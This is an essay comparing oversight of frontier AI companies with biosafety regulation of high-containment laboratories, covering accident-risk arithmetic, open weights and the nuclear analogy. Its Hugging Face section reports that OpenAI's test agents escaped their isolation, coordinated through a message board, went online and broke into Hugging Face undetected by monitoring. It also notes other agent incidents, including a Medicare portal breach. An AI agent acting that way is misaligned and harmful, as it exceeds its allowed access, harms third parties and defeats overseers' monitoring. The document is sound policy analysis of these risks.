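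An analyst can estimate a site's power from images of its halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment, but cannot see the chips inside or what they are being used for. Smaller centres may occupy ordinary buildings, which makes them hard to identify. The Global BioLabs team could check its entries with the laboratories themselves, but AI companies have stronger commercial reasons to withhold this information than the laboratories do.

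Incomplete coverage is the bigger weakness. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its map, then of 86 sites, held 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Global BioLabs might have missed a secret laboratory, but nobody suggests that it missed more than half of all BSL-4 laboratories. The choice of what to count matters here as well. Epoch AI also keeps a database of over 500 chip clusters and supercomputers, and Stanford HAI puts the number of American data centres of every kind at 5,427.

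The thin coverage is most serious for China, which produced nearly a third of 2025's notable models. Epoch AI's overview of its map names sites in the United States and Malaysia but none in China. A separate study in November estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China's sites may be much smaller in general, or only this one may be. Satellites can photograph Chinese data centres as easily as American ones, but the permits that help analysts interpret the pictures are presumably harder to get.

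Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than ownership of BSL-4 laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its estimate doesn't capture every chip. But the owners of chips are often not their users. Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips at New Carlisle and has rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

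A laboratory's address is therefore a better guide to who is responsible for it than a data centre's is. To know the combined risk from AI, regulators would need at least two lists, one of sites and one of developers, and a way to match them.

### Who oversees what

Frontier AI developers do have overseers. Williams and Freund note that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and the EU's code of practice under the AI Act calls for safety and security reports on models. New York has its own law, the RAISE Act. All three built on safety frameworks that companies had written for themselves.

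The US federal government has acted less formally. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

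Some companies have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs" and promises independent evaluators access like that of Anthropic's own risk staff, and a role in reporting incidents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare the companies as few outsiders can.

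METR, however, depends on the company for access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes a similar point about tests for dangerous biological abilities, saying that access varies between developers, companies often set the scope, and nothing obliges them to act on the findings. GAO worried about the CDC's independence because the CDC ran laboratories as well as inspecting them. Evaluators who depend on a company for access to its systems have a different problem, which is at least as serious.

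One way to test the claim that there is "no unified oversight" is to check whether anyone does for AI the job that GAO wanted someone to do for laboratories. Epoch AI does some of the counting, but it has no authority over anyone. None of the arrangements above makes anyone responsible for deciding how many frontier developers or compute sites the world, or even one country, should have, or requires anyone to estimate the combined risk. Anthropic can warn in its risk reports that it considers the risk from the whole industry too high, but such a warning would be a company's opinion of its rivals.

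So the phrase is accurate if the emphasis is on "unified". It would be misleading if it suggested that nobody supervises the industry, especially after a government department took two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The nearest AI parallel to a laboratory release happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The agents had lighter safeguards than OpenAI's public products, but they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and took a limited amount of private data.

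*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. None of OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert until 19 July, and staff traced the attack to OpenAI's agents a day later. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

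OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. They had the known weaknesses fixed, and the tests resumed.

The pattern resembles GAO's Texas A&M case, where outsiders also revealed the problem. OpenAI admitted its incident much sooner than the university, which took a year, but it had less choice about whether the incident became public because its victim had already announced the break-in.

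It is harder to say who had to be told about the incident. According to IT之家, McCandlish said it fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. If that is right, the rules written for frontier AI did not cover the best-known frontier AI accident so far, though other laws may have applied to the theft of data.

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their review to the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the company's response. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations in which researchers could run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

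By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). That delay looks more like the Texas case. The published cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs went well or how many failures the company missed.

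### Would virologists get away with it?

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks comparing the two fields makes AI companies look better than they deserve. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in virology. "Lab 1", which clearly stands for OpenAI, leaks a new virus into a competitor's laboratory, then infects the government of Australia. Other laboratories admit their own leaks. After each incident, an imaginary member of the public asks, with growing disbelief, why the laboratories still regulate themselves.

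The satire's point is that real virologists could not behave like this. Rasmussen writes that institutions, local and federal authorities and sometimes international bodies regulate virology, and that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". When Anthropic's chief executive warned in September that people might use AI to make biological weapons, Rasmussen also called such warnings "an attempt at evading regulation". *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) quotes this remark and points out that the chief executive was asking for regulation at the time.

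Rasmussen is right about the most dangerous pathogens. The select agent rules are binding, and Texas A&M's fine shows that they are enforced. No rules this firm applied to OpenAI in July.

The claim is too broad for virology as a whole. A month before Rasmussen's post, Lingenfelter (2026) noted in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that the main American biosafety manual is advisory and that oversight differs between universities, companies and government laboratories. Lingenfelter thinks we should ask whether similar risks get similar oversight, not whether biology is "regulated". The Japan Times reported that in a 2022 controversy over one group's experiments, the researchers had no duty to inform anyone beyond an internal review board, and that some officials at the National Institutes of Health learned of the work from the press.

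Labs also sometimes take risks they are forbidden to take, as the live anthrax shipments and the SARS escape in Taiwan showed.

The fairest comparison for a private AI company may be a private American biology company that holds no select agents and so falls outside most federal biosafety rules. If the biology company had an accident, the public might well have to rely on it to disclose the accident.

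## The case against, and the points on which it turns

All of this takes for granted that the number of sites matters. There are good reasons to doubt it, starting with the arithmetic.

### Does risk rise with the number of sites?

GAO's formula let every laboratory have its own chance of an accident. It gets simpler if all *N* sites have the same chance *p* of a release in any one year. A single site gets through a single year safely with probability 1 − *p*. For all the sites to get through *T* years, that has to happen *N* × *T* times. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one release is therefore

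1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵀ

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1 per cent. Over ten years, 25 sites have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one release. For 51 sites, the number of BSL-4 laboratories operating in 2023, the chance is about 40 per cent. The expected number of releases roughly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.51, but the chance of at least one doesn't quite double, because a decade with several releases counts only once.

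Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used this formula to argue for banning experiments that make bird flu spread through the air between mammals. They based *p* on CDC records of four infections that staff at American BSL-3 laboratories had failed to detect or report between 2004 and 2010. An average of 292 laboratories were registered over those seven years, so *p* was four in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories doing these experiments for ten years would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape.

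Klotz and Sylvester thought 0.2 per cent was too low, because the 292 included laboratories at levels 2 and 4. But it may be too high. GAO counted 1,362 registered BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, so 292 looks more like the number of registered organisations, which would make the rate per laboratory much lower. An "escape" here means only that an infected worker went home. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports 11 laboratory infections from the same American records, none of which killed anyone or spread.

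Experts can disagree widely about *p* even for a single building. The Department of Homeland Security first put the chance of an infection from a release of foot-and-mouth virus at a planned laboratory in Kansas at about 70 per cent over 50 years, or 2.4 per cent a year. It later cut this to 0.11 per cent over the same 50 years. A National Research Council committee objected that the new figure relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". The table applies both figures to BSL-4 laboratories over a decade. It includes a column for 38 sites because Merler and colleagues give that as the world total for 2010–11, well above the Istanbul workshop's two dozen.

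| Yearly chance per site | 25 sites | 38 sites | 51 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0022% (Kansas, revised) | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 22% | 32% | 40% |
| 2.4% (Kansas, first estimate) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The number of sites makes a difference, but a much smaller one than the disagreement over *p*.

Sites also differ in risk. Suppose one has a yearly risk of 2 per cent and fifty others have 0.01 per cent each. The total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 2.5 per cent a year, and most of it comes from the one bad site. Closing 25 of the good sites would reduce the total only to 2.2 per cent, while bringing the bad one up to the standard of the rest would reduce it to 0.5 per cent. A government with those figures should focus on inspecting the bad site rather than on the total.

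But governments don't have those figures, and someone has to check every site to find the bad one. Each new site could also be a bad one, which matters if newcomers tend to have less experience or weaker governments.

Failures may not be independent either. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists a case from 2004–05 in which a diagnostic testing programme sent H2N2 influenza, the type behind the 1957 pandemic, to 2,750 American laboratories and 3,747 elsewhere without anyone catching it. If each site's own risk stays the same, shared causes like this make bad years rarer but worse. If 51 independent sites each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a release in a year, the chance of at least one release is about 5 per cent. If the sites could only fail together, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, but all 51 would fail at once. The joint attack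 on Hugging Face suggests that copies of an AI model are closer to the second case, since they have the same weights and so the same flaws.

### What the accident records can support

Most accident records list incidents without counting the laboratories or hours of work behind them. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), which Garbuglia and colleagues summarise, is one such record. Only three of its 309 infections and one of its 16 escapes involved pathogens from the highest risk group. That one escape appears to be the forgotten vials of smallpox, which infected nobody. A single type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, many of them in an outbreak that reached students in teaching laboratories. The largest escape, with 10,528 cases of brucellosis, came from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China.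 On this record, most of the known harm began in places that a count of BSL-4 laboratories would leave out.

The record is incomplete, though. Blacksell and colleagues relied on published reports, and few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, covered three more years and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as Blacksell and colleagues had. Manheim and Lewis collected 71 high-risk events, including deliberate attacks, from news stories and official documents as well as journals. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of these events.

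Canada has better figures, because its licensed laboratories must report exposures and the government knows how many licences are active. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed incidents among 1,052 licences, or 67.5 per 1,000. Only one led to a confirmed infection. Between 2016 and 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 incidents per 1,000 licences a year, and private companies averaged 11.5. This is consistent with a few sites carrying much of the risk, though some of the gap may come from busier laboratories or more honest reporting.

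Even Canada has too little data to calculate an incident rate for the most dangerous work. It found no known exposure to a pathogen from the highest risk group in 2024, but only two licences covered such pathogens. If those two had incidents at the national rate, there would still be about an 87 per cent chance of none in a given year. The American figures have the same weakness. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which led to illness or spread, but only about seven of its 230 registered organisations (3 per cent) had BSL-4 laboratories.

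In *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025) tried to compare the risk of laboratory leaks between countries. They added up the floor area of each country's BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories and multiplied the total by a score for how weak the country's biorisk laws are. They used the result as the country's relative chance of starting a pandemic, then simulated 30 days of a COVID-like outbreak spreading from each country along travel routes. Outbreaks starting in India accounted for 30 per cent of the expected infections, those starting in the United States for 11 per cent and those starting in China for 6 per cent.

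These are shares of infections in a pandemic that has already begun, so they don't measure the chance of one starting. The model also can't show whether more laboratories mean more risk, because Tieman and colleagues assumed that risk rises in proportion to floor area. They acknowledge that a large laboratory may be safer per square metre, since it can afford better equipment.

Perhaps risk should be counted per experiment rather than per laboratory. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* quotes a consultancy's estimate that accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. The article multiplies this by four to get a world figure, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the research, then doubles the result to account for deliberate misuse. By this method, doing the same experiments in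 twice as many laboratories wouldn't change the total risk unless the new laboratories were less safe.

For AI there isn't even a bad estimate of *p*. OpenAI's published incidents have no denominator, and it isn't obvious whether to count companies, training runs, or days of work by each copy of a model. A Canadian-style duty to report, with an agreed unit, would be a good start. After a few years, the reports might show whether newcomers have more accidents than established developers, which the argument about spread depends heavily on.

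### Does the danger stay at the site?

A BSL-4 laboratory is meant to keep pathogens in, whereas an AI company wants its model to reach as many customers as possible. If selling access counts as a release, the release rate is close to 100 per cent and the formula is irrelevant.

But a developer keeps far more control by selling access to a model than by publishing its weights. Customers send requests to a model running on computers that the developer controls or rents, and they don't receive the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do in June. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

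*Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025), by a former leader of OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities, describes how quickly an open-weight model can match a leading one. OpenAI previewed o1, then its leading model for step-by-step reasoning, about four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched it with an open-weight model in January 2025. Anthropic tested DeepSeek's model and found few if any barriers to helping with biological weapons, though the model was not yet very capable in that area. By May, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its own Claude Opus 4 would significantly help fairly ordinary people make such weapons. Adler fears an open-weight model with the same ability, but concedes that few people want to make these weapons and that laboratory materials may be harder to get than advice.

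Some followers are closer behind than others. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Scher and Abecassis's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, and uses these figures to argue that no country can achieve one alone.

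The formula can also be applied to the publication of model weights. Suppose ten developers can train a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing the weights. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and the other developers cannot reverse it, however careful they are. The number of developers may therefore matter more for AI than the number of laboratories does for biology, because any one developer could make an irreversible decision for everyone.

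Defenders of the laboratory comparison can reply that pathogens also multiply after they escape. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, in which one worker was infected with a virus similar to the original COVID-19 strain. Without routine testing, 42 per cent of the simulations reached 50 infections within 100 days. Testing the workers weekly cut this to between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly people isolated. Klotz and Sylvester estimate the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic at between 1 and 30 per cent.

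A biological release often doesn't lead to a large outbreak. More than half of those simulated outbreaks stayed small even without testing. Published weights remain available, but they have no effect unless someone wants to use them and has the chips to do it.

The stronger reply is that inspectors could find the places where frontier training happens because, as Scher and colleagues note, it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their own figures show the limits of this. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which puts both below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below California's.

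Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow no more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take up very little space. If training at that scale is dangerous, a map of giant data centres omits most of the places where it could happen.

We can find out by recording how long each dangerous ability takes to get from a closed model to an open-weight one, and how much compute the open-weight developer needed. Counting large sites is worthwhile if developers need years and a huge data centre to catch up, but if they need only months and modest hardware, the count will be out of date almost as soon as it is finished.

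### Who knows the danger beforehand?

Biologists usually have some idea of how dangerous a pathogen is before they handle it. They sort pathogens into the four risk groups that Garbuglia and colleagues describe. Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment may exist. Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment, and they also threaten the wider community. The risk group alone doesn't determine the biosafety level, but a scientist who orders a sample of Ebola virus knows what kind of laboratory it needs before it arrives.

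AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, whereas a laboratory normally chooses the containment level before it grows a pathogen. Governments use training compute as a stand-in for danger partly because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts it, "we often learn of AI capabilities only after the system is trained". By then the weights exist and someone could steal them. According to the same work, no AI company in 2024 met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

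An AI agent can also act on its surroundings. A virus may get out through a cracked drain but can't search for one, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet. A safety test on one model is therefore weak evidence about a more capable one, because the more capable model may find a weakness that the first could not.

Biological classification fails too, most clearly with new pathogens. The bird flu experiments that worried Klotz and Sylvester were meant to produce strains with abilities the natural ones lacked. Nobody can ethically test whether such a strain spreads between people. In that respect virologists know less than AI developers, who can at least test the finished model. Under the 2026 American rules, reviewers have to judge what an experiment is likely to produce, which is much the same forecasting problem that AI regulators have.

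Laboratory workers are also sometimes wrong about which pathogen a sample contains. In 2003 a worker in Singapore caught SARS from what should have been a sample of West Nile virus. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a similar mix-up in 2014, when the CDC sent another laboratory a culture of a mild bird flu, which the recipients discovered also contained the much deadlier H5N1.

These cases weaken the contrast without removing it. Klotz and Sylvester stress that the experiments they want to ban are a very small part of pathogen research, whereas every frontier model is new. The contrast would weaken further if developers could forecast dangerous abilities accurately. Adler says that models get reliably more capable with more data and chips, but that general trend isn't enough to predict when a model will become useful to someone making a weapon. Developers could publish their forecasts before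 training and let outsiders compare them with the test results. If the forecasts proved accurate, regulators could set the safeguards before a model existed, much as a laboratory chooses its containment before a sample arrives.

### The nuclear alternative

The nuclear comparison that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* prefers avoids some of these difficulties, because frontier computing is scarce, expensive and easy to detect. The supply chain for AI chips is even narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

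That would give governments something to bargain with. Under the proposal, an international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. Auditors might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer could mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditors would learn nothing about the work itself. But Klotz and Sylvester also wanted international inspectors to have short-notice access to laboratories doing the riskiest pathogen research, so such inspection isn't unique to the nuclear model.

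The nuclear comparison depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. The 2024 proposal says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many places. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute suggests that algorithms are already improving significantly. But chips are still scarce and a few companies own most of them, so the comparison has lost some, but not all, of its force.

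The nuclear comparison also fits AI chips better than AI models. An inspector can weigh uranium, and stealing some leaves less of it, whereas copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged. In that respect weights are more like anthrax, which a thief can grow from a tiny sample.
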